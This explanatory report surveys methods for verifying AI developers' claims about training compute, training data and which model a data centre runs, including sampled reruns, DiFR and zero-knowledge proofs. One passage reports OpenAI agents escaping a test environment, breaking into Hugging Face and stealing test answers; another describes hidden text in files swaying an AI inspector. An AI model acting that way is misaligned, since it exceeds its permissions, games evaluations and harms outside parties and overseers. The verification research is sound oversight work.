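# How national AI institutes could verify claims about AI development

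## What does it mean to verify a claim about AI development, and who would do it?

In AI governance, verification means using evidence rather than trust to establish whether another party's claim about an AI system is true. The claim may concern how much computing went into the system, what data its developer used, what the machines in a data centre are doing, or which version of a model went through a safety test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, uses two terms from computer security, calling the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. A prover can be a company or a government, and it may be lying.

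### Models, compute and fingerprints

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a list of billions of numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Chips run the model on a batch of text or other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, then repeat the process many thousands of times. A later, much smaller run, called fine-tuning, can change a finished model.

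Inference means running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs such as an answer to a user's question. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so someone who finds a data centre on a satellite image still doesn't know what it is being used for.

Compute is computing power, and its use is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, with about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would then need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 17 days. Developers can easily misstate the size of a model and the amount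 of data, but a verifier can use this arithmetic to check whether those figures are consistent with the number of chips and days of training, which are harder to hide.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might check whether the model can find security flaws in software, or whether it follows instructions it should refuse.

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data at a given time without revealing it. The prover runs a file through a hash function, a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string, and hands over only the string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string, so if the prover later produces the file, the verifier can hash it and see whether anything has changed. (If the contents are easy to guess, the prover first mixes in a random number. Otherwise the verifier could hash one guess after another until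 one matched.)

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way for one scientist to check another's training run. The first scientist divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint, a snapshot that includes the weights, at the start of each. After every pass through the data, the scientist combines the fingerprints of those snapshots into one and puts it on a ledger. The second scientist then reruns segments picked by a random draw held after the fingerprint is on the ledger, so the first cannot prepare just those segments. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more detailed record, with commitments to the weights and data at each training step, so that a verifier can match a checkpoint that turns up later to its place in the run. Neither scheme relies on fingerprints alone for assurance, because a developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, and the commitment only prevents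 the developer from changing the record afterwards.

### Three claims to test the methods on

Suppose a developer states that a training run used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP and only the data on a declared list (the training claim). This would be false if the developer had continued the run past that limit in a second data centre, or had added a few gigabytes of undeclared virology papers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Such a procedure could also establish how much compute the training took.

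The data-centre claim is an operator's statement that a site runs one approved model and nothing else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives two similar claims, that certain chips do only inference and no training, and that the model a company uses for its own AI research passed agreed tests. Amodo builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also asks companies and governments to say which claims they most need checked, since some tools can check only a single claim.

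Finally, a developer may claim that the model it released is the same one it tested for safety. This needs checking because developers keep adjusting a model until release and often afterward. A short round of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards even though the product's name stays the same.

The safety-test claim is positive. The prover has to link two things that exist, the tested weights and the released weights, and matching fingerprints would go some way towards that. The words "no more than" and "only" make the other two claims much harder, because the verifier has to rule things out. Baker and colleagues split the general problem into four tasks:

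- confirm that the declared workload, the work an operator says its chips are doing, took place as described;
- confirm that this work obeys the rule in question;
- confirm that the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- confirm that there is no undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that the verifier has not heard about.

The data-centre claim concerns one site, so the verifier does not need to search for hidden sites. Verifying the training claim requires that search if the developer might have done part of the run elsewhere.

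### What verification does not settle

Evaluation and verification are easy to confuse because both involve testing. An evaluation measures a model, while verification establishes that the measurement was made on the right model and produced the result the developer reported. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier with a perfect set of evaluations might still be unable to run them without exposing secrets, or might not know about a hidden model that needed testing. Conversely, even flawless verification can't make a useless test informative. Checking that a developer stayed within a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, can't show whether the limit makes anyone safer.

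Some claims cannot yet be verified. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party, and that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Nobody can therefore check the claim "this model is safe" in the way they could check "this model scored 12% on this test". The Board thought that a verifier could establish, now or in the near future, the amount and location of compute, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed its declared safety tests.

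Auditing paperwork is not enough either, because the developer wrote the logs, policies and test reports being audited. An auditor may find gaps or contradictions in them, but a consistent set of false documents would pass. The Board does count audits by people among the ways to check a developer, alongside software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. It also holds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks. Verification needs some evidence from a source the developer cannot alter, such as a power meter, a repeated computation or an employee who talks.

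Verifying a claim doesn't require mathematical certainty. Most people in the field work to the standard set out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, Oxford and Cambridge. The paper defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can bear on how likely they are to be true. It criticizes AI companies for publishing many ethical principles that were not binding and that outsiders could not check. One of its examples, a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests", is too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken it.

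The paper sorted possible remedies into institutions, software and hardware. Its remarks on hardware have held up best. A chip performs a known number of operations a second, and people can count it, track it and inspect it, whereas data, code and models are easy to copy. Most later proposals therefore start with chips.

### Checking without taking

The simplest way to check any of the three claims would be for the prover to hand over everything, but no leading developer would agree to that. A copy of the weights is a copy of the product, the training code contains methods that a competitor could reuse, and the records of a working data centre are full of customers' data. Governments also worry that the chips may be doing military or intelligence work. So the verifier must learn whether the claim is true without learning anything else of value. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points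 out that a scheme might be acceptable for road-traffic statistics but hopeless for the Coca-Cola formula. Its paper *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

A verifier who brings a safety test will also want secrecy, because a developer who sees the questions can train the model to pass.

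The problem may be solvable because a verdict is so much smaller than a model. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, while a verdict of "pass" or "fail" takes one bit. If both parties can trust a machine that takes in large amounts of data and releases only the verdict, the verifier can learn the answer but cannot copy the model out. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early design of this kind. The developer saves its code, the order of the training data and periodic snapshots of the weights, and the verifier relies on the result of a computation over these records without seeing them.

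Each side then has to believe that the other has not built a back door into the machine, and the other side may be a state with an excellent intelligence service. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on inputs they keep hidden from each other, but the UN board thought it unlikely to withstand every state-level attack. The board also found that expert estimates of what hardware-based checks between states in general would require ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Harack and colleagues are nearer the optimists. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss. Much of this disagreement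 seems to be about how well hardware can resist a determined state, which nobody has yet tested at scale.

The location and number of a company's chips are less sensitive than what the chips are computing, because they help a competitor far less. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though such a list had obvious military uses.

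### Who would do the checking

Nuclear arms control offers two models of verification. In the first, a standing international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the agency's methods for lessons that might apply to AI. In the second, Washington and Moscow checked each other directly under bilateral treaties. In both cases, verification was limited to finding out whether states were complying. The IAEA reports an apparent breach but leaves it to states to act.

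AI has no such agency. The nearest thing to a public verifier is the national AI institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Since November 2024, a group of governments has worked together through a network of these institutes. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with the UK as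 coordinator. As its new name suggests, the Network works on measuring models, which is different from checking what developers claim about them.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Verification remained a specialist interest for six years after the 2020 paper. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces how that changed. In June the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that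 the agents were taking a test at the time and stole the answers from Hugging Face. The company caught the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Experts whom Nolan consulted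 said companies would want this support from a government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each needs proof that the others are slowing too.

The letter did not specify the tools, but in August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a report that tried to. IFP found the letter's claims thinly justified and the word "pacing" vague, but agreed that preparation was worthwhile. It argues that governments can only agree to limits they can check. With today's methods, a reliable international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of whole data centres, and "pacing" would in practice mean stopping. Better tools would let governments restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest of the industry alone.

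IFP also found that no organisation was responsible for having such tools ready in time, and that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology. Most of its 23 recommendations are for American institutions. The last says that all countries with a national AI institute should build technical capacity for verification together, and that the Network should work on it with institutes outside its membership, including China's. Part of the reason is that American and Chinese developers both run large amounts of compute in third countries, so a verification scheme covering only the United States and China would miss some of the chips.

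## How could an outsider check a training run?

An outsider could check a training run by repeating part of it. Repeating all of it would be more convincing, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every run would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined. Most proposals therefore have the developer keep a detailed record of the run, which the verifier uses to rerun randomly chosen parts.

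The method began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer could prove a model was its own by producing the intermediate weights from training, which nobody else would have, and letting a judge rerun the training between a few of them. Yonadav Shavit adapted this "proof of learning" in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* to check whether developers follow rules on training. Cheating is harder to catch in this setting because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true training record and might pay for the whole run twice over to produce a convincing fake, while someone who steals a model has only the final weights and wants to spend less than the training cost.

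### Repeating a sample of the run

Shavit calls the record of settings, ordered data and checkpoints a training transcript. A check of its segments, the stretches between checkpoints, would go roughly as follows:

1. Before training starts, the developer commits to the code, the settings and the data by handing over their fingerprints. It commits to the checkpoints during the run.
2. Once the record is fixed, the verifier picks segments at random.
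3. For each segment, the developer loads the opening checkpoint, the data and the code into a small cluster of chips that both parties trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster hashes these files and confirms that they match the commitments.
4. The cluster repeats the training for that segment and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the developer reported.
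5. The cluster reports whether the files matched and whether the weights were close enough. Nothing else leaves it.

"Close enough" has a definition. Call the opening checkpoint W₀, the reported closing checkpoint W₁ and the rerun's result W′. Choi and colleagues take the distance between the two results and divide it by the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

error = |W′ − W₁| ÷ ½(|W′ − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|)

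The segment passes if the error is below an agreed tolerance. The error is 0 if the two results are identical and at least 1.4 if they moved at right angles to each other.

Reproducing segments of a training run doesn't prove that the record is genuine, because a developer could fabricate a record that reproduces perfectly. The crudest trick is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Subtler tricks include choosing a convenient starting point or crafting data to push the weights towards a target.

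Choi and colleagues counter these tricks by not letting the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data directly. The developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own, and hashes the result. A public formula turns this final hash into both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints. A developer who trained on one dataset therefore can't later find a more respectable one that fits the same weights.

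### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and different types of chip divide up the work differently. The differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so two runs of the same training process drift apart even if nobody cheats.

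This is why the verifier needs a tolerance. It is hard to set, because honest developers fail if it is too tight and cheats can go undetected if it is too loose. Choi and colleagues admit that their method can't detect very small changes to the weights, which may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, so that the tolerance can be zero. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates at higher precision than it needs, rounds after each intermediate step, and tells the checker which way it rounded numbers that fell close to a rounding boundary. The reruns matched exactly, but the models had only 23 million and 117 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the size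 of a large model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives more recent figures. Making training exactly repeatable added 1.6–8.2% to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which seems acceptable. Repeatability is harder for the largest models, because developers often split single layers across several chips, and the settings that make communication between those chips repeatable currently reduce bandwidth by 64–89%. The paper proposes custom software to fix this.

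Exact arithmetic still wouldn't prevent every mismatch in an honest developer's record, because chips sometimes flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would have between 100 and 1,000. If the developer had divided that run into 100,000 segments, up to 1% of the segments could contain an error, and a verifier who reran 300 might find three mismatches even though the developer hadn't cheated. Nobody can tell a single flipped bit from deliberate tampering, so a dishonest developer could try to pass off tampering as a chip error.

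Telling technical faults from violations is partly a diplomatic problem. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, and will deter nobody if every violation can pass as a fault. The draft calls for trials to learn what false alarms normally look like, and for an agreed procedure to determine whether each mismatch came from error or malice.

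### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, with a test that always recognises a false one. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false and 300 are checked at random, the probability P of checking at least one false segment is about 95%. The table gives other cases. Cankaya calculated those for 1% and 0.1%.

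| Segments checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 1 in 100,000 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | ~100% | 95.0% | 3.0% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the run. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million segments as on 10,000, so checking takes a smaller share of the run's compute when developers divide the run into more segments. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP were divided into 100,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them would take 3 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about nine days.

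Finer pieces need more storage. The weights of a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) take up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill 81 petabytes, not counting the extra data that a rerun needs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last hundred steps in full, plus occasional permanent checkpoints. The developer could recreate the rest from those checkpoints, but only if training is exactly repeatable.

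Sampling is good at catching large lies but very bad at catching small ones. If a developer hid 10% more training by doing double the declared work in a tenth of the segments, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. If only one of 100,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require rerunning 95,000 segments. Longer segments don't help, because the chance of catching a single tampered spot equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats.

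The few gigabytes of undeclared virology papers in the training claim could be hard to detect. Four gigabytes of text is around a billion tokens, or 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token run. If the developer put the papers in one place, they would affect about ten segments in 100,000, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of hitting one. If it spread them evenly, every check would hit an affected segment, but each segment would differ from the record by only 0.01% of its data, and a tolerance wide enough for honest hardware noise might hide that difference. Exactly repeatable training would remove the need for a tolerance, so the checks would catch papers that were spread out, but the developer could still concentrate them in a few segments.

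### Cheaper tests for every segment

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that took little enough compute to run on every segment, so that the verifier would need to rerun only the suspicious ones. The best of these tests uses the fact that just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than comparable text it hasn't seen, and that this advantage then fades. If the developer trained on the declared data, the advantage should appear at the right checkpoint.

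The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the texts. With a 1% sample, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They expose checkpoints that a developer made up, for instance by blending two real ones. They also expose a record that switches from one training run to another halfway through, because the model after the switch has not memorized the earlier data.

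The same measurement sets an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier first finds the jump size that a tenth of unseen texts fall below. If the developer had skipped a whole segment, about a tenth of its texts would fall below that size too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most a fifth of the segment.

Added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues padded single segments of the training run with undeclared data, either 5% computer code or 50% more text of the declared kind. The memorisation test didn't detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far in those segments, and rerunning them confirmed the tampering. A developer could prevent this unusual movement by dropping as much declared data as it added, though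 the skipping test might then detect the omission. Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions in a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. Misreporting the learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step) might also hide the changes.

These were small models. The memorisation effect grew clearer in models of up to a billion weights, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues offer the tests as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure. Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its detection methods secret.

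### Whose machine does the rerun?

Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see everything and would keep it safe. That assumption doesn't hold between rival states, which would have to rely on the trusted cluster instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that report still lists it as an option, and Harack and colleagues include a mutually verified data centre in one of their workable schemes.

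Cankaya's draft proposes putting at least three small clusters inside the developer's data centre, one trusted by each of the two rival parties and one by a third country. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and no answer leaves unless their results match. Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, under the control of a much simpler device that its owner has vetted. The device gives the AI chips the inputs but not the expected result, so a compromised chip can't fake a match. Cankaya thinks the field should stop trying to build chips that both rivals trust. This approach looks more practical, but it is still only a design, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would find its faults.

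Alternatively, the developer could do the rerun on its own machines and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead for training at around 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can cut this by a factor of roughly 100,000. In their design, the developer repeats the training step on ordinary chips, and the proof covers only a random sample of the resulting numbers. By the sampling formula, checking 4,605 numbers leaves a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰ of missing an error that affects 1% of all the numbers. Devices on the network cables also record fingerprints of the traffic between servers during the run, so that the developer can't invent a consistent set of numbers for work that never happened.

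The design would be particularly well suited to checking the compute half of the training claim. Each proof adds the FLOP of its step to a running total, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total passes the declared limit. The estimated cost to the developer is 2–10% of the training budget. The paper's estimate of about 36 months to a working prototype depends on solving several open problems. The riskiest is producing such a proof for the backward half of training, which computes corrections to the model's weights. Nobody had yet done this, even for a language model with a million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses the smaller task of fine-tuning, with proofs that tie the result to a declared data source.

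None of this is ready for a real inspection of a frontier training run. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, treats checks on deployed models as the natural place to test these methods and lists assurance of training as a topic for future research.

### When the model writes its own training data

In the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model writes its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. A scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch.

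The data therefore doesn't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't commit to it in advance or derive the starting seed from it. This removes the main defence against a forged history. Both 2023 papers left this problem unsolved for RL. The gap has become more serious because, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, RL is increasingly important to what the best models can do, even though pre-training still takes the largest single block of compute.

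*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard the rollouts after each round of updates, so that only the weights remain. A developer who wanted an outsider to check its reinforcement learning would have to keep the rollouts, or enough information to reproduce them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch how the second option might work. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a seed. If the developer commits to the seeds, the sampling settings and the current weights, these determine every rollout, and a verifier can regenerate a few to see whether they match the stored text. Small rounding differences matter more here than in pre-training, because one can change a single token, and the rest of the text may then diverge completely.

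The verifier also needs to check the scores. If they come from a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the developer can include the rule in its commitment. If they come from another model, the verifier would also need to check that model's training run. The paper therefore recommends starting with mathematics and coding tasks, which fixed rules can score. These checks are a plan for future work, and the paper's main design does not yet cover RL.

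An outsider can also look for traces of training in the finished model, without a transcript. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to infer whether particular prompts were used in RL on tasks with checkable answers. The auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, but not the training logs. Prompts that the model could already handle well leave only weak traces, because it had little left to learn from them. The method could help a verifier who suspects that a developer used a specific set of exercises. It can't show that a declared list of training prompts is complete, and finding no trace is poor evidence that a prompt was absent.

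### AI inspectors

A successful rerun shows that the declared data produced the weights. Someone still has to check that the data complies with the rules and that, for example, no virology papers have been mislabelled as something harmless. Developers won't let a rival's inspectors read their data, and no team of people could read trillions of tokens anyway. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is also an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

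An AI inspector is a model that does this reading inside the sealed machine. The two parties agree on the model, the question and a short list of permitted answers. The developer loads the code, logs or data, and the machine confirms that they match the earlier commitments. The inspector reads them and gives its answer, and the parties then wipe the machine.

One protocol that Cankaya describes, Agentic Witnessing, allows only four answers: "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 20 questions would reveal no more than 40 bits about the developer's files. The parties would need to limit the number of questions, because a verifier who could ask any number could slowly piece together a secret. They can also test whether the machine has been wiped. One way is to fill its memory with random data that can't be compressed, then request the contents of random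 locations. If the machine returns the correct data fast enough, it has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

Scher and Thiergart raised the idea of a mutually trusted AI verifier in 2024, and said it depended on favourable developments in AI. In one early demonstration, Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude that reads measurements such as a chip's power draw, memory use and temperature, and judges whether the chip is training a model or running one. Reading a developer's code or data for hidden violations is harder, because the developer may have prepared the material to mislead the inspector.

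The main weakness of this approach is that the party under suspicion supplies everything the inspector reads. Text hidden in the files may act as an instruction to the inspector and change its verdict, and the developer may disguise forbidden material as something harmless. A developer who has a copy of the inspector can also test files against it in private until something gets through. Each side may also suspect the other of tampering with the inspector. Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors will gain as much from progress in AI as the systems they are meant to check.

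False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. By the same sampling formula, an inspector that flags one in a thousand honest segments has a 26% chance of accusing an honest developer at least once in 300 checks.

An inspector can deter cheating even if it can sometimes be fooled. A government that wants to cheat secretly will hold back if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the damage exposure would do, outweighs the gain. The developer's commitments make exposure more likely. If the developer has to keep the original files, the verifier can check them years later with a better AI inspector, so a cheat would have to write data today that deceives models nobody has built yet.

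### Runs that the developer doesn't declare

Reruns, proofs and inspections cover only the run that the developer declared. A developer could pass every check, then copy the last checkpoint to a second data centre and continue training there. Comparing the resulting model with the declared weights would reveal the extra training if the developer released that model, but the verifier would have nothing to compare if the developer kept it for its own research. Undeclared work can also enter through the training data. A declared run will reproduce perfectly even if a much larger, undeclared model wrote the text it trained on.

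Shavit accepts that a company could publish fingerprints of all its transcripts without proving that it had trained nothing else. He therefore proposes that each chip record, at random moments, a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint an inspector finds. The verifier could then detect a secret run from fingerprints that no declared transcript accounts for, but only on chips it knows exist.

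## How could an outsider check which model a data centre is running?

Chips that spend all their time running an approved model aren't training a new one. A government that could confirm the data-centre claim would therefore know, without inspecting any training runs, that the site did no training. The same check would help verify the safety-test claim.

Running a model is also easier to check than training one. The weights don't change, so each answer depends only on those weights, the prompt, a few settings and some random numbers. A verifier can therefore use the same checkpoint to repeat a sample of answers on a machine that both parties trust. Alternatively, the verifier can ask the operator for a cryptographic proof that the answers came from the claimed model. Researchers have made both methods work on real language models, but neither can show that the chips weren't also doing other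 work.

### Repeating a sample of answers

The verifier first needs a record of the data entering and leaving the racks, and the operator must not be able to edit that record. Network taps, which are devices on cables that copy the passing traffic or take fingerprints of it, can provide this record. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people at which most participants agreed on a basic design. In this design, the operator declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them using both taps fitted to the existing data centre and a closed cluster of chips from which very little data can leave.

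In such a design, the operator would commit to the approved weights, the software and the settings. The taps would then fingerprint each prompt and answer as it passed. Later, the verifier would pick some answers at random, and the operator would load those answers, their prompts and the weights into the closed cluster. The cluster would confirm that everything matched the commitments and the taps' records, run the approved model on each prompt, and release only a verdict.

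A data centre with very strict security encrypts the traffic between its machines, so a tap would record only scrambled data. The workshop discussed workarounds, which Cankaya doesn't describe. One possibility is that the closed cluster encrypts the declared prompt and answer again and checks whether the result matches what the tap recorded. The operator would also have to commit to its encryption keys, or it might later search for a key that made a different answer match. The participants hadn't decided what to build the taps from. Programmable network cards make experiments easier, while custom-configured chips called FPGAs offer better security.

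The cluster also can't rely on getting an identical answer, because rounding differences affect inference as well as training. In one experiment, a large Qwen model set to always choose the most likely token gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a statistical test for this problem. (The name stands for "divergence from reference".) A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. To vary the answers, the software adds a random number g to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

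z = ℓ + T × g

The random numbers come from a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly, so honest runs differ only through small rounding errors in ℓ. The verifier calculates the totals and measures how far the operator's token falls short of the one that should have won:

gap = z(verifier's token) − z(operator's token)

Suppose the temperature is 1, the approved model scores "cat" at 5.0 and "dog" at 4.0, and the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 and 1.3. The totals are 5.2 and 5.3, so the answer should contain "dog". If the operator's answer contains "cat" instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could cause. If it contains "bicycle", which has a total of −2.5, the gap is 7.8, too large to come from rounding. The test caps the largest gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

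The verifier feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass instead of generating it again. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups. The honest set-ups used different chips, different software and different ways of dividing the model between chips. Each dishonest set-up changed one thing, such as rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse. Other changes included raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, using the wrong seed, and storing the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely.

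Honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens. A detection score of 1 means the test perfectly separated honest batches from altered ones, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The score counts only thresholds that failed at most 1% of honest batches. The test scored above 0.999 on 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, which is less than a page of text. It usually needed 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect the less precise working memory. On the 30-billion-weight model, the test couldn't reliably distinguish the higher temperature from honest noise when the operator and verifier used different chips, but it could when their equipment matched.

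A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a treaty, because a verifier who tested 1,000 honest batches would accuse the operator about ten times. The verifier could set a stricter threshold and use longer batches. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an honest batch. One widely used software package differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison for the largest model, although nobody had tampered with it.

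DiFR leaves less room for cheating than tests that look only at overall statistics. Without the seed, a verifier can check whether the tokens are about as likely as they should be on average, but an operator can pass by adjusting the temperature of a worse model until the average is right. In the experiments, this trick made that kind of test little better than guessing, while DiFR still detected the change.

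A second version of DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal state and can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. A match shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. An operator could therefore run a forbidden model's output through the approved one and submit genuine fingerprints. Checking the tokens against the seed detects this substitution.

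The token test requires the model's weights, so ordinary customers can't use it if the company keeps them secret, although a closed cluster could hold them. The test also averages results over a batch, which would hide a different model used for one answer in 1,000. To catch that, the verifier would have to judge each answer separately. A completely different model should produce large gaps within a short answer, but Karvonen and colleagues only altered settings of the declared model and didn't test a substitute. They also didn't test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject.

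Amodo, which sells this kind of engineering work, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its account gives no results yet, so DiFR's published error rates come from researchers altering their own set-ups, not from attackers trying to get past the whole system. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed that could provide some of that adversarial testing. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

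### Proving an answer without handing over the weights

Recomputation works only if both parties trust the closed cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator produces a file on its own chips, and the verifier checks it on an ordinary computer. The file proves, roughly, that the operator has weights matching the commitment it gave the verifier, and that running the agreed program with those weights on a given prompt produces a given answer.

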